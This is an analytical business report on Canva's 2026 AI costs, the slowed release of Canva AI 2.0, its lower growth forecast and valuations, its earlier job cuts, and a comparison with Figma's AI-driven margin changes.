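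The savings depend much more on the price of the alternative. Besides renting a frontier model or building its own, Canva could rent a small, cheap model or run an *open-weight* model, one whose developer lets anyone download it. Suppose one of these made acceptable images for 0.3 cents each. The 2.65 billion images would then cost $7.95 million a month, and an in-house model at 0.1 cents would save $5.3 million a month instead of $76.85 million.

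The calculation also leaves out the cost of obtaining the model. The table below gives a rough idea of that cost. The headcount and the price of Leonardo come from the reports above, and the other numbers are invented.

| Cost per year | Amount |
|---|---|
| 120 CORE staff at $300,000 each | $36.0 million |
| 1,000 AI chips for training, at $2 an hour each | $17.5 million |
| Price of Leonardo, spread over five years | $74.0 million |
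| Total | $127.5 million |

An in-house model that saves 2.9 cents per image would have to make about 366 million images a month to cover this cost. But Canva has already paid for Leonardo and can't get the money back by renting models again, so only the cost of staff and chips matters for a decision about the future. Covering that would take about 154 million images a month, less than a fifth of Canva's 800 million AI uses. Obrecht's argument therefore looks strong when the alternative is a frontier model at 3 cents per image.

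Compared with the cheap model at 0.3 cents, the saving is only 0.2 cents per image. Canva would then need more than 2.2 billion images a month to cover the same staff and chips, almost three times its total AI use. The table assigns all of CORE's costs to image generation, which overstates the cost because the division also works on layouts and video. But it leaves out failed training runs, the engineers who keep the service running, and idle machines. Canva needs enough chips for its busiest hour, and if they are idle half the time, each image costs about twice as much. Startup Daily similarly noted about Craft that in-house models give Canva more control over costs but still require heavy spending on development and computing.

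Having many free users is therefore a good reason for Canva to avoid expensive models, but a weaker reason to train new ones. Canva has a better case for training its own models when suppliers don't sell what it needs, such as a model that produces designs in Canva's own editable layers. Depending on OpenAI and Google is also risky, because their chatbots can make the posters and advertisements that people come to Canva for.

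In-house models save money only on tasks they can do. In August 2026, four months after the cost claims, Melanie Perkins said Canva had spent too much on the average AI task and relied too heavily on frontier models.

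## The slowed release of Canva AI 2.0

The tasks Perkins was talking about came from Canva AI 2.0, the agent-based version of Canva that the company announced on 16 April 2026. Cliff Obrecht told reporters that Canva was changing from "a design platform with AI tools" into "an AI platform with design tools", according to Capital Brief's *‘Biggest transformation yet’: Canva launches Canva AI 2.0*. By early August, Canva had slowed the release and lowered its growth forecast.

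### How Canva AI 2.0 carries out a request

In older versions of Canva, a user who wanted to turn a poster into a square social media post clicked a resize button. Canva designed that button for people, so before an AI agent could use the feature, Canva had to make it available through an API call, a short message in a fixed format that one program sends to another. The message for resizing might contain the design's name and its new width and height. Canva spent two years rebuilding its product so that an agent can call every feature this way.

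The system's orchestration layer, as Canva calls it, selects which features to use and in what order. Obrecht said Canva had to teach the agent "what to call, when and which to call". According to the company's launch text in Martechvibe's *Canva Unveils Canva AI 2.0 to Power End-to-End Creative Workflows*, one request can start a whole marketing campaign. The agent can also search the web, remember how a user works, and read from Slack, Notion, Zoom, Gmail, Google Drive and Google Calendar.

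Suppose the café owner types, "Promote our jazz night with a poster, three social media posts and an email, and schedule the posts for Friday." The agent might take the steps below. The counts are invented because Canva hasn't published any.

| Step | What does the work | Model calls |
|---|---|---|
| Read the request and make a plan | Language model | 1 |
| Find the café's colours and last month's email | Language model, then ordinary search | 2 |
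| Write the text for five items | Language model | 5 |
| Make two pictures of a saxophonist | Image model | 2 |
| Lay out five designs | Design model | 5 |
| Check the results and correct two of them | Language and design models | 4 |
| Schedule the posts | Language model, then ordinary code | 1 |

The owner's one-sentence request takes 20 model calls. In the previous version, the owner might have asked for one picture and done the rest by hand.

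The agent also adds a cost to features that were almost free for Canva to run. Clicking the button to resize a poster runs ordinary code. If the owner types "make this square" instead, Canva has to pay for a model to process the sentence and select the resize feature.

In a long task, the model also rereads the earlier steps with each call. Models read and write text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and suppliers usually charge by the token. Suppose a task starts with 2,000 tokens of instructions and each step adds 1,000. The first call reads 2,000 tokens and the tenth reads 11,000, for a total of 65,000 over ten calls. Ten unrelated requests of 2,000 tokens each would total 20,000.

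Users can also schedule tasks. If someone asks for a post about technology news every morning, Canva AI has to search, write and lay out a new post each day, even on days when they don't open Canva.

### From launch to slowdown

Canva launched Canva AI 2.0 as a research preview for the first million users who found it on the homepage, less than 0.4% of its 265 million monthly users. SiliconANGLE reported in April that Canva planned to release it more widely "in the coming weeks".

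Cost was already an open question in April, when Perkins discussed it in an interview with The Verge, *Canva’s CEO on its big pivot to AI enterprise software*. The host said in the introduction that they had talked about the price of the tokens needed to automate Canva and what users might have to pay. He noted that the tools were still in beta and that much remained to be worked out.

The slowdown became public on 3 August, when the *Australian Financial Review* reported the lower forecast. In an email to Osmonbekov, quoted in *AI was supposed to power Canva's next act* (2026), Perkins wrote that demand had "significantly exceeded" what Canva expected. The company needed to make each task cheaper before it could support a broad release, she wrote, so it "decided to slow the rollout while we rebuilt the architecture".

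Canva has not said how much demand it had expected, when it made the decision, or how many people had access by then. 董 wrote that Canva had halted the planned release, but Perkins, the better source, spoke only of slowing it.

Free users made the problem worse. Obrecht told The Information that they had been cheap to serve before AI, but that with it "those costs became much higher", according to Bratton's *Figma, Canva Showing Growing Pains of AI Pivot* (2026). He was comparing Canva with and without AI, so the increase he described includes more than the effect of the April launch, though the launch did add a more expensive kind of request.

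Canva's handling of the release is defensible, because a limited preview is partly a way to learn what a product costs before everyone has it, and Canva learned this while it could still delay wider access. But Canva had promised that access within weeks, so it presumably thought it could already afford it.

The evidence of high demand comes mostly from Canva's executives, who would rather describe the product as too popular than as badly costed. The two descriptions are compatible, since Canva could have misjudged the number of users, the cost per task, or both.

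The Information's *Canva Hits AI Speedbump on Costs, ChatGPT Competition* reports that Canva noticed more of its users turning to ChatGPT after OpenAI released a new image model in April that was better at making useful designs such as posters. The source is one unnamed person with knowledge of the situation. This doesn't contradict Perkins, since people with access to Canva AI 2.0 could have used it heavily while people without it went elsewhere. If so, Canva may have lost some of those users because of the slower release.

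### What the lower forecast is worth

Canva cut its forecast for 2026 revenue growth from 30% to 20%. The cut equals $400 million when measured against Canva's annualized revenue at the end of 2025, which was $4 billion, but the forecast may use a different measure of revenue.

| Base for 2025 | 30% growth | 20% growth | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4.0 billion, annualized at year-end | $5.2 billion | $4.8 billion | $400 million |
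| $3.5 billion, from Canva's review of the year | $4.55 billion | $4.2 billion | $350 million |
| About $3.0 billion, likely recognized revenue | $3.9 billion | $3.6 billion | $300 million |

The last row is probably the closest. Canva compared its recognized revenue for the second quarter with an internal target, so its forecast for the year probably uses the same measure. If the forecast refers to annualized revenue instead, the $400 million is a difference in the yearly rate at the end of December, and Canva would lose much less than that in 2026.

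In every row, Canva still expects to grow. The difference is revenue it had hoped to add.

The new forecast of 20% growth for the year also implies growth below 20% in the second half. Revenue rose 25.2% in the second quarter, which was already below Canva's internal target. If revenue grew at about that rate throughout the first half, it would have to grow only about 15% in the second half to reach 20% for the year. Companies sometimes choose a forecast they expect to beat, so the 15% estimate may be too low.

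A slower release reduces revenue because Canva had expected the new AI features to persuade more people to subscribe. Canva could either give everyone the product and pay for all their requests, or hold it back and sell fewer subscriptions. The published accounts don't show how much of the roughly $300 million came from the delay and how much from other causes, such as ChatGPT.

### Cheap models and an expensive product

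In April, Canva claimed that its in-house models cost up to 30 times less than comparable frontier models, yet in August it was slowing the release of Canva AI 2.0 because of the cost of AI. The simplest explanation is that, as Bratton reported, the in-house image and video models "weren't ready in time for the rollout". 董 adds that Canva therefore had to keep relying on more expensive outside models when it mattered most.

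That explanation is puzzling because Canva published speed and cost figures for three of those models on launch day. 9to5Mac's *Canva AI 2.0 introduces memory, connectors, and automated workflows* describes the new interface as based on them. Obrecht also said in April that in-house models let Canva offer much of its AI to free users.

Canva most likely used some in-house models at launch, but for less of the work than it had planned. A model can be good enough to test, or to use in one feature, before it can handle most of a new product's requests. Canva might have lacked the chips to run its models for so many people, or the models' images might not have been good enough for some jobs. The Information's reporters could also have been referring to newer models that Canva was still training, such as Craft, which came out in October.

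Image and video models are also only part of the system. There is no full public breakdown of which company's model does what in Canva AI 2.0, but the reporting supports a partial one:

| Part of a task | What probably ran it at launch |
|---|---|
| Understanding the request, planning and choosing features | A third-party language model, though Canva has not confirmed this |
| Layout and editable layers | The Canva Design Model |
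| Pictures and video | Third-party models for much of the work, with some in-house models |
| Resizing, scheduling and manual edits | Ordinary code |

The first row is an inference. None of the in-house models that Canva has described in detail is a general language model, and Perkins said the company had relied too heavily on frontier models. The second row is better supported. The Canva Design Model powers Canva AI 2.0, according to a summary of Canva's announcement by Gilbane, a publication about content technology.

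Suppose, with invented prices, that a task costs 20 cents, with 12 cents for the language model, 2 cents for layout and 6 cents for pictures. If Canva switches to a picture model that is 30 times cheaper, the pictures cost 0.2 cents and the whole task costs 14.2 cents, a saving of only 29%.

The same reasoning applies to Perkins's statement that Canva cut the cost per task by nearly 90% between April and August. If the whole reduction came from new picture and video models, pictures and video must have made up at least that share of the cost at launch. Otherwise, Canva also made planning and writing much cheaper.

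Perkins's remark about rebuilding the architecture suggests that Canva also worked on the agent, but she didn't give details. Canva could have sent easy steps to smaller models, combined several calls into one, or stored text that the model had already read so that it didn't pay full price to read it again. Its suppliers may also have lowered their prices. In the future, Canva could run some models on users' phones or laptops so that it doesn't pay for that computing, which Obrecht told Gordon in April it was exploring.

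### Is Canva's AI bill smaller than before?

It's unclear whether the 90% cost reduction solved the problem. Perkins also wrote that people were creating three times as many designs as in the previous version of Canva AI, but the cost reduction is measured from the launch of Canva AI 2.0. Canva hasn't published how much more a task cost at launch than in the old version, which one would need to know to combine the two figures.

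If a task in the old version cost 1 cent, a task at launch cost *k* cents, where *k* is the missing number, and after a 90% reduction it costs 0.1*k* cents. If people used to carry out 100 tasks, the total was 100 cents. If the number of designs is a fair guide to the number of tasks, they now carry out 300, and the total is 300 × 0.1*k* = 30*k* cents, or 0.3*k* times the old total.

| Cost of a task at launch, compared with the old version (*k*) | Cost of a task after the reduction | Total bill, compared with the old version |
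|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.1 times | 0.3 times |
| 3.3 times | 0.33 times | About the same |
| 5 times | 0.5 times | 1.5 times |
| 10 times | The same | 3 times |
| 20 times | 2 times | 6 times |

If *k* is above about 3.3, Canva pays more in total than it did before Canva AI 2.0, even after the reduction. In the row where *k* is 5, each task costs half as much as in the old version, but the total bill is 50% higher.

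*k* was probably above 3.3. An agent that plans, writes, draws and checks can easily make five or ten times as many model calls as a feature that produces one picture. Canva's earlier growth also suggests a higher cost per request. An executive said at the April briefing that Canva AI usage had tripled over the previous year, according to BusinessWorld's *Canva AI 2.0 brings agentic, automation features to power end-to-end design process*, and there was no report of Canva holding back its AI features then. A second tripling would have cost more in dollars because it started from a higher level, but something besides the number of requests probably changed in 2026, most likely the cost of each one.

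The threshold of 3.3 is approximate. "Nearly 90%" might mean 88%, which would lower the threshold to 2.8, or 85%, which would lower it to 2.2. The number of designs is also an imperfect measure of the number of tasks. If users now go back and forth with the agent and make twice as many requests per design, the threshold falls to 1.7. If a typical task now produces two designs instead of one, as it might in a campaign, the number of tasks has risen by only half and the threshold is 6.7.

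Dina (2026), in *Canva's backers cut $7.1bn as the AI bill comes due*, similarly argued that the extra designs use up part of the saving. A larger AI bill would not necessarily be bad for Canva, though, because subscription revenue could exceed the added cost if enough of the people making those designs subscribe.

Perkins's figures are least informative about the cost of a full release, which was the reason for the slowdown. If the preview had stayed at one million users, opening it to all 265 million would multiply the number of tasks by 265, assuming everyone used it as much as the first million did. At a tenth of the original cost per task, Canva would pay 26.5 times what it paid for the preview at launch.

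That is too pessimistic, because people who try a new feature early tend to be keener on it than other users. If the other 264 million each made only a tenth as many requests as the early users, the bill would be about 2.7 times that of the original preview. The actual bill depends on how much ordinary users want an agent to do for them, and Canva initially underestimated demand.

### Lower valuations and a later listing

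The Australian venture capital firms Blackbird and Airtree cut their valuation of Canva by 17%, from $42 billion to $34.9 billion. Some headlines gave the reduction as $10 billion instead of $7.1 billion because they used Australian dollars.

Canva's own independent valuation fell further, from $38.9 billion to $31 billion, or 20%. It sets the price at which employees can sell their shares, so it affects staff more directly than the investors' figure does. Dina calls it "not an opinion" for that reason, but a valuer still has to estimate it. Dina also notes that nobody had bought or sold Canva shares at either of the new prices. In September, Gordon still gave $42 billion as the last known valuation, perhaps because that figure came from an actual sale of employees' shares a year earlier.

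The lower forecast explains only part of these reductions. Expected revenue for 2026 fell from 130% of the 2025 figure to 120%, a drop of about 8%. If investors had paid the same amount for each dollar of expected revenue, the valuation would also have fallen by about 8%, so the rest of the fall must reflect a lower price per dollar. Slower growth and higher costs are good reasons to pay less, but so is a general decline in the value of software companies. Adobe's shares had already lost more than 30% in the year to April. Canva's internal valuation also fell over a year, so some of that drop may have come before the August forecast.

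The State of AI, a website about the industry, went too far when it wrote that losing customers to competitors and a weak software market "had nothing to do with any of it". The Information had reported that users were moving to ChatGPT, and *Question marks over valuation as Canva makes AI pivot* (Shilovsky, 2026) described a significant fall in the prices of technology companies as investors worked out how AI would affect them.

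Canva had already postponed its stock-market listing before the slowdown. In November 2025, Obrecht had called a listing "probably imminent in the next couple of years". In April 2026, around the time of the launch, he said that Canva was "fully IPO ready" (ready for an initial public offering, its first sale of shares to the public) but would wait until 2027, according to *Canva delays IPO to 2027, shifts to AI usage pricing*. He wanted Canva's new way of charging for AI to settle first. At that point, he also said that Canva's shares were still trading at around the $42 billion valuation.

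The slowdown made that condition harder to meet, because Canva had just learned what its AI costs and had less reason to be confident in its prices. Derek Hernandez, the PitchBook analyst, thought Canva had slowed the release partly to protect its profits ahead of a listing, perhaps in 2027. By 20 August, Shilovsky considered that date less certain. Gary Tian, a finance professor at Macquarie University in Sydney, told him that slower growth and higher costs make "a premium valuation harder to defend", but that Canva is profitable and has no urgent need to raise money.

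Gordon repeated the 2027 target in September, but attributed it to Obrecht's interview with Capital Brief. The coverage contains no newer date from Canva.

### Adams's account and the state of the release

Cameron Adams discussed the slowdown with the design magazine Creative Bloq in September. *Why Canva hit the brakes on its huge AI rollout* (John, 2026) summarises his main lesson for other companies as looking beyond the hype around the biggest AI models. This agrees with Perkins's admission about frontier models and suggests that companies should pay for the most capable model only when a task needs it.

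Adams had made a related argument on the business podcast Masters of Scale. According to *The quiet reinvention of a $42b business*, he thinks models are becoming commodities, so a company needs some other advantage over its competitors. If he is right, Canva's costs should fall whether or not it trains its own models, because suppliers of similar models have to compete on price. Canva's advantage would then be its huge number of users and an editor they already know, more than its in-house models.

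He told Gordon something similar in early September. People can't simply "hit send" on what AI produces, he said, and need somewhere to "dive in, move things around, change the words". This is partly a view about good design, but manual edits would also help reduce the bill.

Canva does not appear to have announced that the full release has resumed. In a September article, Gordon wrote that Canva still needed to lower task costs before it could offer the features more broadly. Canva has released other AI products since then, including the image model Craft in October, but that release doesn't give every user the agent. Perkins hasn't said publicly what cost per task would be low enough, so outsiders can't tell how close Canva is.

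In *Design software Canva's latest advance is an 'AI off' switch*, published on 20 November, Foley (2026) reported that Canva had added a way to turn AI off, and welcomed it as a response to the backlash against AI. The switch might reduce Canva's computing costs a little, although people who dislike AI probably made few AI requests before it was added.

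## Smaller job cuts before November 2026

While Canva was developing these products, it cut jobs in at least two parts of the company. It laid off ten technical writers in March 2025 and reportedly cut more than 30 finance jobs in early 2026. In March 2026, a message from Cliff Obrecht led staff to fear much larger cuts.

### Were the November cuts Canva's first?

In 2025, a Canva spokesperson confirmed the technical writers' layoffs, according to ChannelNews' *Canva Lays Off Technical Writers Amid AI Push*, which described them as the company's first known round of redundancies. However, Stan, relying on The Information, called the November 2026 round Canva's first job cuts since its founding, and Human Resources Director called it the first redundancy round in the company's 13 years.

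Canva had cut jobs before November 2026, but the November round was the first to affect the whole company. The percentages below are based on an assumed workforce of 5,000 in 2025 and 5,800 in 2026.

| Date | Staff concerned | Number | Share of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Technical writers | 10 laid off | 0.2% |
| Early 2026 | Finance | More than 30 jobs, reportedly | About 0.5% |
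| November 2026 | The whole company | 1,271 affected, including role changes and relocations | 22% |

Even if only 300 of the 1,271 lose their jobs, the November round will be nine or ten times the size of the finance cut.

The confusion may come from shortening "no mass layoffs" to "no layoffs". In March 2023, when many technology companies were cutting staff, Canva's head of people, Jennie Rogerson, said it had no plans to lay anyone off. *The $26 billion design startup Canva refuses to conduct layoffs* (Burton and Confino, 2023) added that Canva had avoided mass layoffs throughout its history. That was still true after it laid off the writers, because ten people out of 5,000 is not a mass layoff.

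Canva had 3,500 employees in 2023. To avoid job cuts, it had decided in January 2022 to hire fewer people, and it had a team called Pathways that helped staff move to new roles inside the company. Pathways had received almost 300 applications and arranged 60 moves, including one from customer support in the Philippines to human resources.

### The technical writers

Technical writers write and update guides and manuals for customers or a company's own staff. Canva laid off 10 of its 12 technical writers on 28 March 2025, according to Startup Daily's *Generating your AI grave?* (2025), which drew on reporting by the *Australian Financial Review*. The head of technical writing appeared to be among those laid off.

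In mid-2024, about nine months earlier, Canva's founders had told an all-staff meeting to use AI wherever possible. Employees who spoke anonymously to the *Australian Financial Review* said they had followed that instruction, and that Canva had assured them its growing use of AI would not lead to layoffs. The reports don't give the assurance's exact wording, so it could have been a firm promise or a statement about Canva's plans at the time.

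Canva did not tell staff that AI was the reason for the redundancies. In its public statement, it said engineers were taking on more of the responsibility for documentation, with "new tools" to help them. When Startup Daily published its article, Canva had not yet said whether those tools used AI.

City AM's later article *Canva's AI gambit rekindles the human cost debate* explains more clearly that, according to Canva, developers would use AI to write and maintain the documentation themselves. Canva's European head, Duncan Clark, told the newspaper, "It's not about AI replacing people, it's about rethinking how work gets done".

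Clark's distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't settle whether the writers lost their jobs because of AI. Suppose an engineer changes how one of Canva's internal systems stores uploaded pictures, and the guide to that system needs a new page. A technical writer would interview the engineer, write the page and have the engineer check it. With a language model, the engineer can paste in the changed code, ask for a draft and correct it. The engineer is still responsible for the page, but the company no longer needs a writer to produce it.

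Canva could also have given the documentation work to its engineers without using AI. If ten writers each worked 38 hours a week, they spent 380 hours on documentation. Split evenly among 2,000 engineers (a number invented for this example), that is about 11 minutes each per week. In practice some engineers would do more than others, and many are slower at explaining things than a professional writer. AI drafts would make the arrangement more practical, especially for engineers who dislike writing.

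AI probably took over part of the documentation work, mostly the first drafts, and engineers took over the rest. This fits Canva's statement, City AM's account and the founders' instruction. Canva has not published how much time engineers now spend on documentation or whether it is as good as before, so the size of AI's share is unknown.

ChannelNews reports that some people inside Canva insisted cost was not the motive. The likely saving was small for a company with billions of dollars in revenue. The cuts also came after a year in which Canva had reportedly hired 1,000 people, so it was not trying to shrink its workforce overall. The company said it would try to find the writers other roles, and offered those who left at least six months' pay, the same minimum as in November 2026.

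Two of the twelve writers kept their jobs in 2025. Blackbird's *Customer Education Specialist*, a Canva job advertisement online in May 2026, described a job that involved working closely with technical writers. The advertisement is weak evidence that Canva still employed technical writers, because companies often reuse old text in job advertisements.

This episode is the strongest evidence among the earlier ones that AI has replaced work at Canva. Giving the writers' work to engineers also resembled, on a small scale, one part of the November restructuring, in which Perkins wanted to merge narrow specialist jobs into broader ones.

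But the comparison applies to only some of the 1,271 affected staff. Language models are particularly good at drafting text, which was a large part of the writers' job. The writers' situation differs from that of a manager whose layer Canva removes or a product specialist it asks to move to Sydney. The 2025 layoffs make it plausible that AI contributed to some of the specialist cuts, but they can't show which ones or how many.

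### Departures in 2025 and the finance cuts

According to Offshore Watch, an anonymous website that tracks Australian jobs moved overseas and cites the *Australian Financial Review*, dozens more people had left Canva's sales, finance, security and IT teams by September 2025, and the company denied that AI was the reason. Canva reportedly used a five-level performance ranking every six months to push out its weakest performers.

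It is unclear whether these departures were job cuts. When a company dismisses someone for poor performance, it can hire a replacement. In a redundancy, it no longer needs anyone in that job, although other staff may take over the tasks. The number of people who left therefore doesn't show how many jobs disappeared, whether because of AI or anything else.

The finance cut came a few months later. Information Age wrote in November 2026 that Canva had "reportedly cut more than 30 finance roles earlier this year", but didn't describe the jobs or give a reason for the cut. Accounts of the cut don't appear to include a public explanation from Canva.

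Canva was trying to automate finance work around that time. In a job advertisement posted on 20 February, *Manager, Finance Transformation* (2026), Canva said it was making its finance processes "smarter, simpler, and more empowering". The job involved automation and AI-based tools. For example, a model could match suppliers' invoices to orders, so that staff only had to check the exceptions.

The advertisement makes AI a plausible cause of the cut, but it doesn't mention the cut. It might even be evidence against AI as the cause, if Canva was only starting to look for someone to lead the automation when it cut the jobs. Companies have automated finance work with ordinary software for decades, so a job lost to automation isn't necessarily lost to generative AI.

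Canva might also have moved some of the work abroad. According to Offshore Watch, Canva had more than 850 people in the Philippines in 2023, some of them in finance, and start-ups could hire remote staff in Manila for 50% to 70% less than in Australia. There is no report that the finance jobs went there, but this explanation is about as well supported as the AI one.

The finance cut shows that Canva was reducing at least one team months before Perkins announced the restructuring, and before the slower growth forecast became public in August. Without a stated reason or a list of roles, it is poor evidence of AI replacing work at Canva or of why Canva cut other jobs in November.

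### Obrecht's Slack message

In an internal Slack message, Obrecht linked to a popular social media post about Anthropic, which had made 73 releases in 52 days. "This is the new bar," he wrote, according to Capital Brief's *‘This is a new bar’*. He added that Canva would not be competitive if it was "not working at this velocity".

He also attached a screenshot of a Google search that listed Anthropic's headcount as 2,300 to 2,500, with the figure highlighted. Canva had about 5,000 employees. Staff understood him to mean that half as many people could do the same job and that cuts could follow.

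Obrecht posted the message in the last full week of March 2026. *Spooked Canvanauts*, an issue of the newsletter Letter of Intent from around 30 March, dates it to the previous week. The 52 days began in February, so they ended no earlier than 24 March, which leaves only a few days when he could have posted it.

The comparison with Anthropic was crude. A company with 5,000 staff would have needed about 150 releases in those 52 days to match Anthropic's rate per employee, but a release can be anything from a new model to a small feature. Product Compass, a newsletter for product managers, made a similar count of 74 Anthropic releases in the 52 days from 1 February. Only 13 concerned models and the core platform, while 28 were for Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers. Obrecht may have used a different list, but it probably contained a similar mixture.

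Canva also needs different kinds of staff from Anthropic, because it has to support its many users and supply them with templates. Anthropic's figures don't show how many people that takes, or how much of Anthropic's speed came from AI rather than from its products, its management or the kind of people it hires.

Obrecht deleted the message within hours, after staff complained, but by then employees were discussing possible redundancies on Blind, a website for anonymous posts about employers. A Blind spokesperson told Capital Brief that Canva's employees felt nervous and underappreciated. People who post anonymously about layoffs are probably more worried than their colleagues, so the posts don't show how common these fears were. But the fears were understandable, since staff said Canva had given them a similar assurance before it laid off the technical writers.

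Perkins then posted her own message to reassure staff that things were going well, and a company spokesperson said there were no plans for layoffs. This was Canva's second such denial within weeks. The Australian had reported earlier that Obrecht told staff in Leonardo's video unit on a video call about possible job losses. Lachlan Andrews, Canva's head of corporate communications, said that "no job losses were discussed or communicated to the team", according to Capital Brief.

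The March statement, made just over seven months before the restructuring, described Canva's plans at the time and did not rule out later layoffs. Canva may also have distinguished between a company-wide round of layoffs and smaller cuts like those in finance, but the spokesperson's reported words don't make this clear.

Some evidence suggests that Canva still expected to grow. By mid-June, Obrecht had told an audience at Sunrise, a conference run by Canva's investor Blackbird, that headcount growth would slow to 5%, from 50% in earlier years. For a company of 5,800, that would mean about 290 more people. Capital Brief's *Canva bucks tech employment slowdown with 'intentional' global hiring spree* reported that Canva had also advertised more than 300 jobs in areas such as product, AI and overseas sales. These plans make it more likely that the March denial was true when Canva issued it, and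 that the company decided on large cuts only as its growth weakened.

A company can recruit AI researchers while it prepares to lay off other staff, so hiring plans do not prove that no layoffs are coming. Total headcount would not show whether Canva was already changing the mix of skills it wanted.

The Slack message is therefore better evidence of what Obrecht expected from staff than of what AI could already do at Canva. He was more specific at Sunrise. Capital Brief's *As AI layoffs ravage tech, Cliff Obrecht explains what it takes* describes a seven-level scale on which Canva grades its engineers' use of AI, from letting it complete lines of code to "running a team of agents autonomously 24/7". Obrecht said Canva was raising the level it expected in each specialty.

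An engineer at the top of this scale might do work that once needed several people. But the coverage doesn't give the number of engineers who had reached that level, or how much more they produced. It also contains no evidence that Canva used the grades to decide whom to lay off in November.

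## Figma, Atlassian and other software companies under the same pressure

In August 2026, investors were worried about AI costs at Figma as well as at Canva. Figma makes online software that professionals use to design apps and websites. It listed on the New York Stock Exchange in July 2025, so unlike Canva, it has to publish its costs every quarter.

### Figma's falling margin

Figma published its second-quarter results on 5 August, two days after news of Canva's lower forecast. Figma (2026) reported revenue of $370.1 million, up 48% from a year earlier, and forecast 36% growth for the third quarter. Its shares fell 16%, according to The Next Web's *Figma grew 48% and raised its outlook*. Investors disliked that Figma had raised its revenue forecast for the year by $40 million but left its profit forecast unchanged, which meant it planned to spend all the extra money.

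Figma's free-cash-flow margin also fell, from 27% in the first quarter to 14% in the second. This margin is the share of revenue a company has left in cash after paying its running costs and buying equipment. Osmonbekov presented the drop as part of the cost of AI.

Most of that drop was probably seasonal. Fortune (2026) gives the margins for 2025, when the same thing happened:

| Figma's free-cash-flow margin | First quarter | Second quarter | Fall |
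|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 41% | 24% | 17 points |
| 2026 | 27% | 14% | 13 points |

Figma holds its annual conference, Config, in the second quarter, and more than 10,000 people came to San Francisco for it in 2026. Sales and marketing spending rose by about $29 million from the first quarter to the second, while free cash flow fell by about $35 million. Excluding stock-based compensation, the direct cost of serving customers, which includes inference, fell from about $64 million to $58 million. Running AI for customers therefore can't explain why the margin halved in three months.

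The effect of AI is much clearer in a comparison with the same quarter a year earlier, when Figma also held a conference. The margin fell from 24% to 14% between the two quarters. In Figma's *Prepared Remarks* (2026) for investors, chief financial officer Praveer Melwani said inference was the largest single reason for the change. The direct cost of serving customers more than doubled over the year, from $27.9 million to $60.5 million, while revenue grew by half.

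### What one more dollar of sales costs

These accounts offer a test of Derek Hernandez's argument that AI ends the near-zero cost of serving one more software customer. In the second quarter of 2025, Figma spent about 11 cents of each dollar of revenue on serving customers. Over the next year, its quarterly revenue rose by $120.4 million and its cost of serving customers rose by $32.6 million, or 27 cents for each additional dollar of revenue, more than twice the earlier rate. Some of that increase went on ordinary hosting and customer support, so it overstates the cost of AI alone.

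Hernandez is therefore right about the direction, although the cost was never quite zero and Figma still kept 73 cents of each additional dollar. That is a good business by most standards, but a worse one than investors had paid for.

### Slower growth or thinner margins

Hernandez told Osmonbekov that Canva and Figma had hit "the same wall" within days of each other, "but they cited it in different places". Canva reported slower growth, and Figma reported thinner margins. The difference is largely due to what each company did with its new AI product.

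Suppose a software company had revenue of $100 million last year. A new AI tool would bring in an extra $10 million of subscriptions this year but cost $15 million to run. The company can release the tool now or wait until it is cheaper to run. All the numbers are invented.

| | Release now | Hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue this year | $130 million | $120 million |
| Growth | 30% | 20% |
| Ordinary cost of serving customers | $12 million | $12 million |
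| Cost of running the AI tool | $15 million | $0 |
| Left after serving customers | $103 million | $108 million |
| Gross margin | 79% | 90% |

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. The tool costs the same to run whether the company releases it now or waits. Releasing it shows outsiders healthy growth but a poor margin, while waiting keeps the margin fine but makes growth look disappointing.

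Canva mostly chose to wait. Figma released a free test version of its AI agent to customers in June. Other test features, including one for animation, were also free, and Melwani said Figma paid for the inference with no revenue to offset it. By 31 July, more than half of the customers who spend over $10,000 a year with Figma were using the agent every week.

The contrast is less clear than Hernandez's remark suggests, because Canva doesn't publish its gross margin. It was paying for a million people to try Canva AI 2.0, as well as for its older AI tools, so its margin may have shrunk too. Outsiders learned about its growth because the forecast reached a newspaper.

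Figma was also in a better position to charge for AI use. Its customers are mostly companies that already pay for each user, and each paid account includes a monthly allowance of AI credits. Figma began enforcing the credit limits on 18 March. The Next Web (2026) reported that more than 75% of the higher-tier users who exceeded their limits continued to pay for credits, while about 5% left Figma. In the first full quarter with the limits in place, Figma's adjusted gross margin, which excludes stock-based compensation, rose by 2.5 percentage points to 85%.

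Canva can put limits on its subscribers too, and planned to in April. But about 88% of its users pay nothing, and a student who runs out of free credits while making a poster is much less likely to buy extra ones than a design team with a deadline and a company budget.

### Figma's latest quarter

Figma published its third-quarter results on 4 November, within about a day of Perkins's note to Canva's staff. Revenue rose 43% to $391.4 million, according to *FIG Stock Could Surprise Wall Street as Figma Pushes Deeper Into AI* (Jadeja, 2026). Figma had alarmed investors in August by forecasting that growth would slow to 36%, but the slowdown was much milder. It expects 33% growth in the fourth quarter, though that forecast may also be cautious, since the third-quarter one was seven points too low.

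Figma's adjusted gross margin was 82%, down from 86% a year earlier, so the company had lost its second-quarter improvement. Free test features are a likely reason, since Melwani had warned in August that they would make the margin uneven.

Figma seems comfortable with lower margins. In October Melwani said he would "take the hit on margin" if it allowed Figma to reach a much larger market, and that he didn't know whether gross margin would ever return to the low 90s. *Figma CFO says design platform willing to put margins on the line*, a Reuters story published by KSL, also reports that the company expects to be able to raise prices later. In November Figma gave customers more AI credits at the same price, which Melwani acknowledged might reduce revenue in the short term.

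Like Canva, Figma is trying to replace some of the models it rents with its own, which it trained on its design data and uses for specific jobs inside its agent. It also sends simpler tasks to cheaper models and switches between suppliers. EconoTimes' *Figma Expands AI Credits at Current Prices as Shares Fall 7%* (2026) reports that the in-house model's share of the work doubled by the third quarter, and that users reversed the AI's changes less often. The savings are hard to judge because Figma did not give the share itself, and a rise from 5% to 10% would affect its costs far less than a rise from 30% to 60%.

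Like Canva, Figma had rising inference costs and was building its own models, but it does not appear to have announced a round of job cuts. In August it discussed the departures of two senior executives, a new office in São Paulo and more investment in sales teams, and the November coverage mentions no layoffs. Small cuts can go unreported, but Figma was still spending more on its staff. Its research and development costs, excluding share payments, rose from about $77 million to $106 million in a year.

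Figma's growth helps explain why it could afford this. If its second-quarter revenue had grown by 20%, the rate Canva forecast for 2026, revenue would have been about $70 million lower. With serving costs of 27 cents per dollar of revenue, that would have reduced profit by about $51 million, turning Figma's adjusted operating profit of $36 million into a loss of about $15 million. This assumes that Figma kept every other cost the same, which a company growing that slowly probably wouldn't do. Cutting staff would have been one of the obvious ways to reduce the loss.

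### WiseTech, Atlassian and Squarespace

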